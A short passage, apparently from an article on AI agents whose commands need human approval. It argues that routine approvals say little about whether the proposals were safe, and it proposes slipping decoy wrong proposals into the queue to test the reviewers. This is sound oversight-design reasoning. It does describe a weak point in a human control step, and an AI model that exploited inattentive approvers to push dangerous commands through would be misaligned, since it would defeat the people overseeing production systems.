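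Approvals are also weak evidence that the proposals were right, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. A team can test its reviewers by occasionally adding wrong proposals to the approval queue, which the gateway will never execute, and counting how many the engineers reject. If they reject few, a month of approvals is no reason to give the agent more freedom, and the approval step protects production less than the team believes.
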